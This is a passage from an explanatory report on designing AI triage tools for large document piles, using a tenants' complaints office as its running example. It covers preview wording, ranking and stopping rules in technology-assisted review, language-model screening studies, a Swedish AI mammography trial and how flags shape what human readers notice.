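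Every participant in the experiment had to look at the reviews, whereas shoppers on a real website can stop at the summary and miss evidence that might change their minds. The researchers also made negative summaries by reversing the claims in real positive ones, and vice versa, so the contrasts were starker than most shoppers would see. A person choosing garbage bags for an imaginary friend also has less at stake than an officer deciding whether a family is in danger.

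### Adding answers to an abstract and marks to a paper

Researchers deciding which papers to read have much the same problem as the officer. Fok's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Human-AI Mechanisms for Scholarly Knowledge Synthesis*, describes two tools for them, one that adds answers to a paper's abstract and one that marks sentences in the paper itself.

The first tool, Qlarify, underlines phrases in the abstract. When the reader clicks on a phrase and picks a question, a language model uses the full paper to write an explanation of up to three sentences directly below. A quotation button then shows the paragraph that best supports the explanation, and the reader can click through to that paragraph in the paper.

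Fok asked 12 people to shortlist papers for a seminar, giving them 15 minutes with each of three systems. With ordinary abstracts, they opened an average of 5.3 papers and spent 539 seconds in them. With Qlarify, they opened 3.7 and spent 201 seconds. Twelve people are too few for the difference in papers opened to mean much, but the drop in reading time is hard to dismiss. Some of the drop was probably unavoidable, since time spent expanding abstracts left less for the papers. Yet people said Qlarify made them more motivated to explore papers deeply (6.3 out of 7, compared with 4.2 for ordinary abstracts), even though they spent less time in them.

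At a conference in 2023, 275 people tried Qlarify without a set task. They looked at the supporting paragraph for 14.8% of the explanations and went on to the paper in about 40% of those cases, or for roughly one explanation in 17. This is not necessarily bad for triage, since a reader who rules out an irrelevant paper saves time. But the explanations have to be right, and Fok's team found wrong details in seven of the 120 they checked.

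The underlining also influenced what people selected. In the conference trial, 80% of the time they started from a phrase the software had underlined, although they could have selected any words. One participant in an earlier study noticed that she tended to default to whatever was underlined. A link inside a preview is also a kind of flag, because it suggests which part of the source to ask about.

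Scim highlights sentences in a paper in different colours according to whether they describe its aims, novelty, methods or results. *Scim* (2022), an earlier paper on the tool, describes how it spreads the highlights so that most paragraphs contain at least one. This avoids long unmarked stretches, which readers might assume are unimportant. The approach suits somebody who wants a general impression of a paper, but it would be wrong for a tool that flags hazards, because so many marks would hide the one that mattered.

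Fok tested Scim with 19 people who had to find answers in papers. When the answer was highlighted, they took 94 seconds on average, against 127 in an ordinary document reader. When the answer was not highlighted, they took 95 seconds against 108, a difference that could be chance. Highlights in the wrong place did not slow people down. But these participants knew there was an answer and kept looking until they found it. The officer has less reason to keep looking, because she does not know whether an unmarked page contains anything she needs.

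Fok's team added the highlights to a public website for reading papers and ran a randomised trial in which half of the users could see them. Over about seven weeks, 20,200 people opened papers for which highlights were available. Those who could see the highlights looked at about as many papers, and scrolled about as far, as those who could not. Unlike Qlarify and AI Overviews, the highlights did not reduce how much of the source people looked at. This is encouraging for marks inside a document, but only 19% of people actively used the feature, and people can scroll past a paragraph without reading it. Fok also warns that such tools may lead people to skim when they should read closely.

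### Choosing the words

These results are relevant to five choices a designer must make: the preview's length, whether it quotes or paraphrases, whether it gives a finding or only a subject, where its link leads, and what appears before the source.

**Length** matters because longer previews leave the officer less time to open letters. The table assumes she has 75 hours for the whole pile, reads all 10,000 previews at 250 words a minute and spends three minutes on each letter she opens.

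| Words in each preview | Time spent on previews | Letters she can still open |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 hours | 1,300 |
| 40 | About 27 hours | About 970 |
| 100 | About 67 hours | About 170 |

If each preview is 100 words long, she has almost no time left for the letters and ends up reading the previews instead. She could save time by reading previews of only the highest-ranked letters, but then she would know nothing about the rest.

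**Quotation** shows her the tenant's own words and lets her judge them. A paraphrase is shorter and can combine facts from different pages, but it can also turn a yellow flame into "a fault". A quoted sentence, however, may make little sense by itself. Several people who used Scim for two weeks complained that highlighted passages lacked context. A quotation is worth the extra words for anything that might be dangerous, while two words of paraphrase are enough for a rent query.

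**A finding**, such as "possible carbon monoxide leak", gets attention fastest. But it also gives the officer the tool's conclusion before she has seen the evidence, when *First Impressions* suggests it will influence her most. Naming only the subject leaves the conclusion to her, though she may still act without opening the letter. A finding that nothing is wrong, such as "no hazard reported", never belongs in a preview, because it gives the officer a reason not to open the letter, and in the running example it would be false for 40 letters.

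**The link** should open the letter at the passage, with the whole paragraph in view. When Fok's team tried shorter excerpts as evidence, readers sometimes lacked the context to understand them, and readers found it confusing when every sentence had its own evidence. But people who arrive at a passage may read only that passage. Qlarify's users spent an average of 32 seconds in a paper when they came through the evidence link and 56 seconds when they opened it from the title. If the officer is about to close a complaint, the software should open the letter at page one and mark page three in the margin.

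A preview has to come before the source to help a reader choose what to open, but everything else can come later. The office could show a subject and a quotation in the inbox, let the officer read the letter and record what she thinks it needs, and only then show the tool's summary or its assessment of how serious the problem is. She could still use that output to catch something she had missed, but it would not have influenced how she read the letter. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for letters where a mistake would be serious.

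### Three previews of one letter

The same tenant's letter could appear in the officer's inbox in any of these forms:

- "Tenant paid March rent twice and wants a refund. Boiler needs a repair."
- "Rent charge, pages 1–2. Boiler and daughter's health, page 3."
- "'The boiler flame has gone yellow and my daughter keeps getting headaches', page 3. Also: rent charge."

The preview about a refund and a repair gives her everything she needs to create two routine jobs, one for accounts and one for an engineer. It contains nothing false, but it gives her no reason to open the letter, so the family may wait weeks for an ordinary repair. This preview would still score best if the office counted jobs created per hour.

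The preview that lists subjects gives her almost nothing to act on. She cannot tell what is wrong with the boiler or the daughter, and the odd pairing of a boiler with a child's health is a strong cue to turn to page three. That cue works only if she is curious and has three minutes to spare. On a busy afternoon she may see "rent charge" first and read no further, so the designer should put the boiler before the rent, even though the tenant put the rent first.

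The preview with the quotation works best if she knows what a yellow flame can mean. She can then phone the tenant at once, tell the family to turn off the boiler and get into fresh air, and read the letter afterwards. Leaving the letter unopened for those few minutes fully qualifies as good abandonment, because the preview has given her enough information to do the most urgent thing correctly. If she does not know what the symptoms mean, the quotation may look like a minor complaint about a boiler and a child with a cold. The office could add a fixed line, such as "check for carbon monoxide", beside any quotation about boiler flames. That would give her a conclusion before she has read the letter, but an unnecessary phone call is far less serious than a missed leak, which could kill someone.

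The quotation is the best of the three for this letter, but the software still has to find the right sentence in three pages. For the 40 hazards the tool misses, the preview would probably mention only the rent.

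## Ranking documents and deciding how many to read

The officer can still find a hazard that the tool failed to flag if she reads far enough down the list. The tool's score substitutes for her reading of every letter below the cut-off where she stops, so choosing that cut-off is the main safety decision in a ranking tool.

In the running example, the 1,000 top-ranked letters contain 160 hazards. Suppose the next 1,000 contain another 20, and the remaining 8,000 contain the last 20. At three minutes a letter, the officer finds a hazard about every 19 minutes in the first thousand, every two and a half hours in the second, and every 20 hours after that. If she stops after 2,000 letters, she has spent 100 hours and found 180 of the 200 hazards, a recall of 90%. Finding the other 20 would take another 400 hours.

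The landlord's managers should decide whether finding one more possible gas leak is worth 20 hours of staff time, because they answer for the tenants' safety. If they don't, the supplier's default or the officer's available time will determine the cut-off.

They also need to recheck the cut-off once the tool is in use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography software on 115,973 past scans from Britain's National Health Service, followed by a trial run at 12 sites. The new scans differed enough from the old ones that the cut-off needed resetting. A complaints tool tuned on summer mail could have the same problem in winter, when more tenants write about heating.

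### How technology-assisted review works

Lawyers and medical researchers faced this problem long before complaints offices had AI tools. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search its files and hand over the documents that bear on the case. A systematic review, which tries to gather all the research on a question, starts with a large pile of titles and abstracts from database searches, and guidelines usually ask two people to read each one. Both fields use technology-assisted review, in which software ranks the documents and learns from the decisions of the people reading them. In the complaints office it would have five steps:

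1. The officer reads a first batch of letters, known as the seed set, and marks each one as a hazard or not.
2. The software learns which features distinguish the hazards and gives every unread letter a score.
3. She reads from the top of the ranking and marks those letters too.
4. The software retrains on all the letters she has marked and ranks the rest again.
5. She repeats steps 3 and 4 until she decides to stop.

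Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, simulated this process on 81 collections of records that people had already screened in full. Each simulation began with 500 randomly chosen records, and the software usually retrained after every 25 to 200 more. Reading 500 random records would take the officer 25 hours and turn up about ten hazards, which is few for the software to learn from. She could add known hazards from earlier years, but the software might then mostly find similar ones.

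Good rankings could save a lot of reading. In Repke and colleagues' simulations, the median share of records that had to be read to find 99% of the relevant ones was 49%. The share was 32% or less in a quarter of the simulations and at least 66% in another quarter. But they could identify these stopping points only because they already knew which records were relevant.

The rate of finds doesn't fall smoothly either. In early experiments, the researchers often saw long stretches with nothing relevant, followed by a new cluster. They suspect that the model ranks the kinds of record it already recognises above other relevant ones. In the complaints office, the seed set might include letters about boilers and bare wires but none about loose balcony railings. The officer would read the boiler and wiring letters, then dozens of harmless ones, and conclude that she had finished when the balcony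 letters were still further down the list. A larger random seed set makes this less likely.

Ranking is also useful to people who intend to read everything and so don't need a stopping rule. In *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024) point out that reviewers can start on the next stage sooner if the relevant records come first. They can also assign two readers to the top of the list and one to the rest.

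### Rules for stopping

A common rule is to stop after a run of irrelevant documents. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) mentions runs of 50 and 200. In the officer's second thousand letters, one in 50 reports a hazard. If those letters are in random order, she will on average meet 50 harmless letters in a row before she has read 100 of the thousand. She would then stop and miss most of the 20 hazards. A longer run might have worked, but she can't know the right length in advance. Callaghan and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the 50-document rule gave a recall of 53% or less in about one trial in 20, and the most common saving in work was zero.

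*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls rules of this kind heuristic and distinguishes them from rules that estimate recall from a random sample and from rules that change the review process to make an estimate possible. It recommends sampling when a legal case requires a statistical guarantee.

Repke and colleagues tested 15 rules, six of which are in the table below. Some have no recall target to miss, so the table gives their average recall instead.

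| Rule | When reading stops | What it guarantees | Result in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run of irrelevant records | After a fixed number in a row | Nothing | Average recall 34% |
| Knee | When finds slow down sharply | Nothing | Average recall 90%, but 36% or less in a tenth of runs |
| 2399 rule | After 2,399 records, plus about 1.2 for each relevant one found | Nothing | Average recall 99% |
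| Estimate from a random start | When finds reach the target share of the estimated total | Nothing, because it ignores the error in the estimate | Missed a 95% target in 51% of runs |
| Hidden known items | When enough relevant records that people already knew about have turned up | The target, at a stated confidence | Missed an 80% target in 1% of runs, and a 95% target in almost none |
| CMH test | When a statistical test rejects the possibility that recall is below the target | The target, at a stated confidence | Never missed a target |

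The 2399 rule looks better than it is. It never stopped early in 37 of the 81 collections, because those had fewer than 2,399 records. The number also stays the same however large the collection is.

The estimate from a random start fails because small samples are unreliable. A random sample of 500 letters should contain ten hazards, but could easily contain six. The officer would then estimate that the whole pile held 120, stop after finding 114, or 95% of that estimate, and miss the other 86 of the 200 hazards actually in the pile.

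Hidden known items give a proper guarantee, but someone has to find them first. Repke and colleagues calculate that an 80% target requires 15 such items. If the officer had none on file, she would have to read about 750 randomly chosen letters to find 15.

*Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) introduced the CMH test. It was the only one of the 15 rules that never stopped before reaching its target, though Müller-Hansen also co-wrote the comparison. With a 95% target, it required reading on average another 34% of the records that remained after the target had been reached. If the officer had found 95% of the hazards by letter 3,000, that would mean another 2,400 letters, or 120 hours. Reviewers can reduce this extra work by accepting a lower confidence level. The comparison left out collections in which fewer than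 1% of records were relevant, so it provides little evidence about very rare hazards.

Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, developed sampling rules with valid guarantees for reviews in which people keep reading documents and retraining the model until they stop. They found that reading past the target adds a lot of work, and that a larger sample nearly always reduces the total work of the review. A small sample gives an imprecise estimate, so people have to read much further to be sure of reaching the target.

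The right recall target depends on how much harm a missed document could do. Repke and colleagues note that legal reviews seem to accept 70% or less, while *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) gives 95% as the usual benchmark for systematic reviews. The complaints office would leave 60 hazard letters unread at 70% and ten at 95%.

*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) and *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) propose dropping recall targets and stopping when further documents are unlikely to change the decision the review informs. This makes sense for a review estimating how well a drug works, because the fortieth trial may barely change the estimate. It would also suit a landlord who wants to know which estate has the most damp. It does not suit a search for hazards, because the 200th letter concerns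 a different family from the first 199, and finding those letters does not make that family safer.

### Sampling the letters nobody has read

Suppose the officer stops after 2,000 letters. She knows she has found 180 hazards but not that 20 remain, so she cannot calculate her recall. She can estimate it by reading a random sample of 1,000 of the 8,000 unread letters, which would take 50 hours.

Even if no letter in the sample reports a hazard, some of the other unread letters might. If 0.3% of the unread letters did, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 5% of the time. So if she finds none, she can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of the unread letters, or 24, report a hazard. Her recall would then be at least 180 out of 204, or 88%.

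If the sample contains three hazards, the upper limit rises to about 0.78%, or 62 letters, and recall could be as low as 74%. These limits are one-sided, which suits an officer who only wants to know the worst plausible case. Many statistics programs report two-sided 95% intervals, which are wider and would put the upper limits at 30 and 70 letters and the lowest plausible recall at 86% and 72%.

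With 20 hazards in 8,000 letters, a random sample of 1,000 contains two or three on average, and none only about 7% of the time. So although her recall is really 90%, she will usually have to report that it might be below 80%.

Assurance gets more expensive as hazards get rarer:

| Hazards in all 10,000 letters | Found in the top 2,000 | Found in a sample of 1,000 | Most that she may have missed | Lowest plausible recall |
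|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 0 | 24 | 88% |
| 200 | 180 | 3 | 62 | 74% |
| 20 | 18 | 0 | 24 | 43% |

In the bottom row, the ranking is just as good and the sample again contains no hazards, but 24 possible misses matter far more when she has found only 18 hazards. To show that her recall was at least 88%, she would have to read about 5,000 of the unread letters and find no hazards. Even with 200 hazards, showing a recall of 95% would take a hazard-free sample of about 2,500 letters, more than she read in the first place.

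She could instead spend the 50 hours on letters 2,001 to 3,000. If the ranking is good, she would find more hazards there than in a random thousand, but she would learn little about the 7,000 letters below them. An office that receives mail all year can spread the work by sampling 100 unread letters a week and pooling ten weeks of results, as long as the tool and the mail don't change much in that time.

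These calculations assume she recognises every hazard in the letters she samples. If she overlooks the yellow flame on page three, the sample will make the ranking look better than it is.

### Language models as screeners

A language model can return a decision or a score for each document from a written instruction, such as "include any letter describing something that could injure somebody", so it does not need a seed set. Researchers have tested this mainly by comparing models' choices with those of people who screened the same records for systematic reviews.

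The results differ widely, even for one model. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* tested three models on the titles and abstracts from five reviews. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found 90% to 100% of the relevant studies, depending on the review, and would have cut the reading by 62% to 97%. Qwen 2.5 would have cut it further but found only 77% to 89%. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* found that small models could catch every relevant record in the reviews it covered, but they also let through many irrelevant ones.

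*SESR-Eval* (2025) tested models on software engineering reviews and found none that combined high recall with reasonable precision. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, found 46% of the relevant studies with a precision of 56%. Seven of the models performed about equally well, and two small ones did worse. Once a model was large enough, the choice of model seemed to matter less than how well the review suited this kind of screening.

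Screening results also depend on the prompt. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested 515 prompts on four reviews. Recall averaged 83.6%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, and the models correctly rejected only 36.6% of irrelevant records. With those averages, the officer would have to read nearly 6,400 letters and would still miss 33 hazards. Prompts that gave the model less information about the review tended to raise recall but scored lower on a measure that combines recall with precision.

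Changing the prompt can therefore move the cut-off unintentionally. *SESR-Eval* similarly found that when models rated records on a scale, the results depended markedly on the rating at which a record counted as "include". A tool that returns only "hazard" or "no hazard" hides the cut-off. An office would do better to ask for a score, read the highest-scoring documents first, and sample the rest, as with any other ranking.

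Newer models have overtaken most of those in these studies, so an office buying a tool now may well get higher average recall. The differences in recall between reviews are more likely to persist, since they seem to depend partly on the material. All these studies used research papers, mostly just their titles and abstracts, so they don't show how well a model would find a mention of a boiler on the third page of a letter about rent.

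People also make mistakes when they screen abstracts. Flemyng and co-authors (2025) cite an estimate that a person working alone has a 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. They suggest that AI could act as a second reviewer in rapid reviews, which often have only one. Their paper is a joint position statement for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews in health care, and three similar bodies. It allows review authors to use AI if they can show that it does not compromise the review's rigour, and it calls for human oversight and full reporting of any AI that makes or suggests judgements.

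Flemyng, in *Right tool, right job*, advises reviewers who use language-model tools to either check the output themselves or validate the tool within their own review, because good results elsewhere are not enough. There is still no agreement on how good a tool has to be.

In a project called CESAR, Cochrane is testing screening tools against human-only screening in about 15 review updates. It will drop a tool if its measured recall is below 80% or the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval is below 95%. This test is lenient when there are few relevant studies. A tool that found 17 of 20 would stay in, because its measured recall would be 85% and its interval would reach about 97%. Passing shows that a tool is worth studying further, not that it finds 95% of relevant studies.

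Guidance on stopping early has been more cautious. Callaghan and colleagues reported in 2024 that Cochrane's handbook did not recommend it. Newer guidance, whose aims Cochrane supports, calls stopping rules "largely overconfident", according to *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a page by the software company Nested Knowledge. Reviewers have often stopped early anyway without explaining how they decided when to stop. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* found 96 published reviews in which software had excluded records that nobody read, and 57 of them did not give the stopping rule.

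### The Swedish mammography trial

Most of the evidence on ranking comes from simulations, but a Swedish trial tested it in actual breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read every scan. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard double reading or to a procedure in which an AI score determined how many radiologists read the scan.

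*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. When the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the scan, as usual. The radiologists, not the software, decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

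| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings, and its radiologists found more cancers with about the same rate of false alarms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the results for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. These results matter because finding more cancers at screening may not be a benefit if the extra ones would never have caused harm. Sensitivity, the medical term for recall,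 is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers.

According to an ecancer article on the results, AI-supported screening reduced later diagnoses by 12%. That is the difference in the table, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as it was designed to do, but it did not show that AI-supported screening prevents interval cancers.

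We also canntell how much of the benefit came from routing, because the software did more than choose the number of readers. It marked suspicious areas on scans with risk scores of 8 to 10, though radiologists were told to look at each scan without the marks first. They could see the risk score from the start and were told to call back women in the top 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. The US rule for triage software, by contrast, does not allow it to mark images.

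Routing alone is unlikely to explain the extra cancers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Removing the second reader from about 92% of scans should therefore have lowered detection slightly if nothing else had changed, but detection rose by 1.4 per 1,000. The scores and marks probably account for much of the gain, by making radiologists look harder at the right scans and the right places. To measure the effect of routing, a trial would need another group in which the software chose the number of readers but showed them no scores or marks.

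The trial did not test leaving scans unread either, although its results might tempt a manager to try. Lång and colleagues give the figures by score for the first 40,000 or so women in the AI-supported group:

| Risk score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans read per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Leaving the lowest group unread would have saved radiologists from reading three-quarters of the scans and missed only six of the 244 cancers they found. But those 244 exclude the cancers the radiologists missed. In earlier studies of the same software, scans that scored 10 accounted for 87% to 90% of the cancers screening found, but only 45% of interval cancers. A cut-off based on the cancers readers found would therefore look safer than it was.

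The complaints office has the same problem, because hazards that both the software and the officer overlook will not appear in any sample she reads. The landlord could look for the equivalent of interval cancers, such as gas leaks, fires and injuries that come to light months later, and check whether the tenant had already written about the cause. If so, the landlord could find out whether the ranking had put the letter below the cut-off or the officer had opened it and missed the hazard.

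## Keeping readers alert to what was not flagged

An officer who opens the tenant's letter can still miss the boiler, and a flag elsewhere in the letter can make that more likely. Suppose the tenant had also mentioned a loose stair rail on page one, and the software marked that sentence but not the one about the yellow flame on page three. The mark would draw the officer's attention to page one, and she might take the lack of marks on page three to mean that nothing there was dangerous. She might also stop reading once she had dealt with the stairs, because few letters mention one hazard, let alone two.

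### What a mark does to its surroundings

In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (1998), Yeh, Wickens and Seagull studied this problem for the US Army. Sixteen people, half of them military, searched hilly terrain projected on the walls of a room for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines. On a simulated helmet display, an arrow pointed towards every tank and turned into a frame once the tank came into view. No arrow ever pointed towards the target soldiers. In one trial in ten, a nuclear device also appeared close to a tank or a soldier. The researchers made the device stand out more than the other targets and told everyone that finding it took priority.

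People found the device 72% of the time when it was near a soldier, but only 53% when it was near a tank with an arrow. They found nearly all of the tanks and soldiers. Half of the land mines also had arrows, and people found those much faster than the rest.

The experiment does not prove that the arrows narrowed people's attention. Tanks and soldiers look different, which could account for some of the gap. Each trial also ended once the person had reported one object, so anyone who followed the arrow to the tank had no chance to look further. The officer could make the same mistake even if her attention doesn't narrow, because she may create a job from the marked sentence about the stairs and then file the letter without looking further.

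Less reliable cues seem to distract people less from targets they aren't expecting. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets with cues that were right either every time or 75% of the time. The less reliable cues helped less with expected targets but also drew less attention away from unexpected ones. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, likewise found that people noticed unexpected targets more often when the cues were partly reliable.

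*Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) compared cues shown in a headset. The most effective cue was also the one people most often followed when it was wrong, without examining the images carefully. Making a flag more accurate may therefore make readers less likely to notice what it misses.

### Marks and messages on mammograms

Computer-aided detection is software that marks possible cancers on a scan. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) tested different ways of showing the marks to students who had first learned what the cancers looked like. In each condition, the students searched 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. Of those 100, 60 had a red box around the cancer, 20 had a box around the wrong area, and 20 had no box. A box also appeared on a quarter of the healthy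 scans.

When the boxes appeared with the scan, students in one of the experiments missed only 6% of the correctly marked cancers. They missed far more of the other cancers, especially those with no box. None of these experiments had a condition entirely without boxes, so it is unclear how many cancers the students would have missed anyway. But in earlier experiments that did have one, Kunar reports, correct marks improved detection, while misplaced or missing marks led to many more misses.

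A bright red box is hard to ignore, so the problem might have been the box itself. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced it with a written message beside the scan, such as "Cancer Present", which gave no location. They ran four experiments, each with 36 to 39 people and 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The messages correctly flagged 20 of the cancers, missed the other ten, and wrongly flagged a third of the healthy scans. Unflagged scans had no message in two experiments and a message such as "Cancer Absent" in the other two.

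People still relied on the software too much, so flagging a whole letter could cause the same problem as marking a sentence. They missed fewer cancers when the software's message was definite and appeared only as an alert. This supports omitting explicit all-clears, such as "no hazard reported", from unflagged letters as well as previews.

### Why rare hazards make readers stop early

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Kunar describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did. Other experiments suggest this happens because people stop searching sooner, often before they have looked at the target, and because they want more evidence before saying a target is there.

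Experts have the same difficulty. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer remained rare. According to Kunar, the radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a separate session, where half of them showed cancer, and missed a much smaller share.

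A triage tool makes hazards rarer among the letters it leaves unflagged. In the running example, hazards make up 2% of all the mail but only 0.44% of the unflagged letters, and better recall would lower that share further. This rarity is likely to make the officer least alert when reading the letters in which only she can catch a hazard.

### When flags do more good than harm

A simple calculation shows how much harm a tool can do to the reading of unflagged letters before it stops being worthwhile. It uses four rates:

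- *s* is the share of hazards that the tool flags, which is its recall.
- *f* is the share of flagged hazards that the officer recognises.
- *u* is the share of unflagged hazards that she finds while using the tool.
- *h* is the share of all hazards that she would find without it.

With the tool, she finds *s* × *f* of the hazards through flags and (1 − *s*) × *u* without them. The tool helps if

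*s* × *f* + (1 − *s*) × *u* > *h*

or, rearranged, if

*u* > (*h* − *s* × *f*) / (1 − *s*).

Suppose 200 letters contain hazards, and a reader would find 160 of them (80%) without the tool. If the tool flags 160 and she recognises 95% of those, she finds 152. To match her unaided total, she would also need to find eight of the 40 unflagged hazards. The tool therefore helps only if *u*, the share of unflagged hazards she finds, is more than 20%. In this example, she can become much less careful with unflagged letters before the tool makes her miss more hazards overall.

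That margin is sensitive to the other rates:

| Hazards the tool flags (*s*) | Flagged hazards she recognises (*f*) | Hazards she finds unaided (*h*) | Unflagged hazards she must find (*u*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 80% | More than 20% |
| 80% | 85% | 80% | More than 60% |
| 60% | 95% | 80% | More than 57.5% |
| 80% | 95% | 90% | More than 70% |
| 90% | 95% | 80% | None |

The case in the second row could easily happen. Five out of six flags in the running example are false alarms, so the officer may start to dismiss flags too quickly and miss some of the real hazards among them.

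The unaided rate has to reflect the time she has. Finding 80% of the hazards without the tool requires reading all 10,000 letters, which takes 500 hours. If she has only 75 hours, she can read 1,500 letters in the order they arrived. About 30 of those report a hazard and she finds 24, so her unaided rate is 12% of the hazards in all 10,000 letters. With the tool, she finds 152 hazards in the first 50 hours, even if she never opens an unflagged letter. For an overloaded office, the flags are almost certainly worth having. They are more likely to do overall harm in an office that was already reading everything carefully.

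A tool can also pass this test and still leave some tenants worse off. Suppose that without flags the officer would find 134 of the 160 hazards that the tool can recognise and 26 of the 40 that it cannot. With flags she finds 152 and 12. The total found rises from 160 to 164, but 14 fewer of the tenants whose letters the tool misread get help. If the tool tends to misread letters written in mild words or imperfect English, the loss falls mainly on the tenants who write them. The formula also counts all hazards as equally serious, so an office should calculate it separately for dangers such as gas leaks.

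### Effort and evidence when the task is reading text

Most of these experiments used images. Two recent ones on fact-checking used text, but neither asked people to search a long document for something rare.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, the economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to estimate the probability that each one was. In the first stage, 1,501 people saw this estimate for all 30 of their statements. In the second, about 2,000 people each judged statements under five arrangements, including one with no estimate.

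Agarwal and colleagues report that showing people the AI's estimates reduced their effort by 9% to 11%. People reported using outside sources for 63% of statements when they saw an estimate and 69% when they did not. In the first stage, they also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated as fifty-fifty. Some of the 40% gap may be because those statements were easier, since people working without estimates also did slightly better on statements the AI rated with high confidence.

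Despite the lost effort, people judged more statements correctly with the estimates (72.3%) than without them (68.9%). Accepting the AI's answer every time would have given 73.3%, so if anything they followed it too rarely. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this underuse mainly to people's overconfidence in their own judgement, and hardly at all to distrust of the AI. A complaints office therefore can't assume that its staff will trust the tool too much. Some may ignore correct flags, which lowers *f*, and others may stop looking for anything the tool did not flag, which lowers *u*.

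The best arrangement let the software decide the statements it was confident about and gave people the rest, along with its estimates. This arrangement was 74.9% accurate, and leaving out the estimates made almost no difference (74.7%). Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, involving people would barely improve on leaving every statement to the software.

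This is a serious argument for substitution in classifying short statements. It applies less well to hazards, because the calculation treats a false alarm and a missed hazard as equally bad. A landlord should be willing to check many harmless letters to avoid overlooking one gas leak. The method can accommodate other aims, but somebody would first have to decide how many unnecessary checks are acceptable to avoid missing one leak.

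In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied whether people would look at the material behind an AI verdict. They showed 208 people eight claims each, with the AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. Two evidence documents were one click away on the same screen. A third of the participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, a third saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the rest saw no real explanation. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

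Without an explanation, 83% of people opened all of the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% in the two groups that got one. Much like the informative previews described earlier, the explanations gave people enough to decide without opening the source. But people in all three groups accepted wrong verdicts between 32% and 39% of the time, and the differences could be chance. So the extra reading did not measurably protect people from the AI's mistakes.

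People opened evidence far more often in this experiment than they click on links in search results, probably because the documents were already on the screen. That supports putting the flagged paragraph directly in front of the officer, without explaining why the tool flagged it. But Warren and colleagues gave people the documents the AI had used, so the experiment could not show whether people would look for anything the AI had left out. An officer may carefully check every flagged paragraph and still never read the pages with no flags.

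### What the remedies cost

Designers have suggested several ways to keep readers alert. The table estimates how much of the complaints office's time five of them would take, assuming that the officer takes three minutes to read a letter, 30 seconds to read only a marked passage, and 15 seconds to look at the marks after reading the letter.

| Remedy | Cost in time |
|---|---|
| Read each of the 1,000 flagged letters before seeing the marks | About 4 hours if she would have read the whole letter anyway, or 46 if she would have read only the marked passage |
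| Add a middle grade, "possible hazard", covering another 500 letters | 25 hours |
| State how many hazards the tool misses | Seconds, plus any extra time she then spends searching |
| Add 106 test letters to a batch of 1,000 unflagged ones | About 5 hours, plus the time to prepare them |
| Raise the cut-off so that the tool flags 500 fewer letters | Saves 25 hours, but leaves more hazards unflagged |

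#### Reading before seeing the flags

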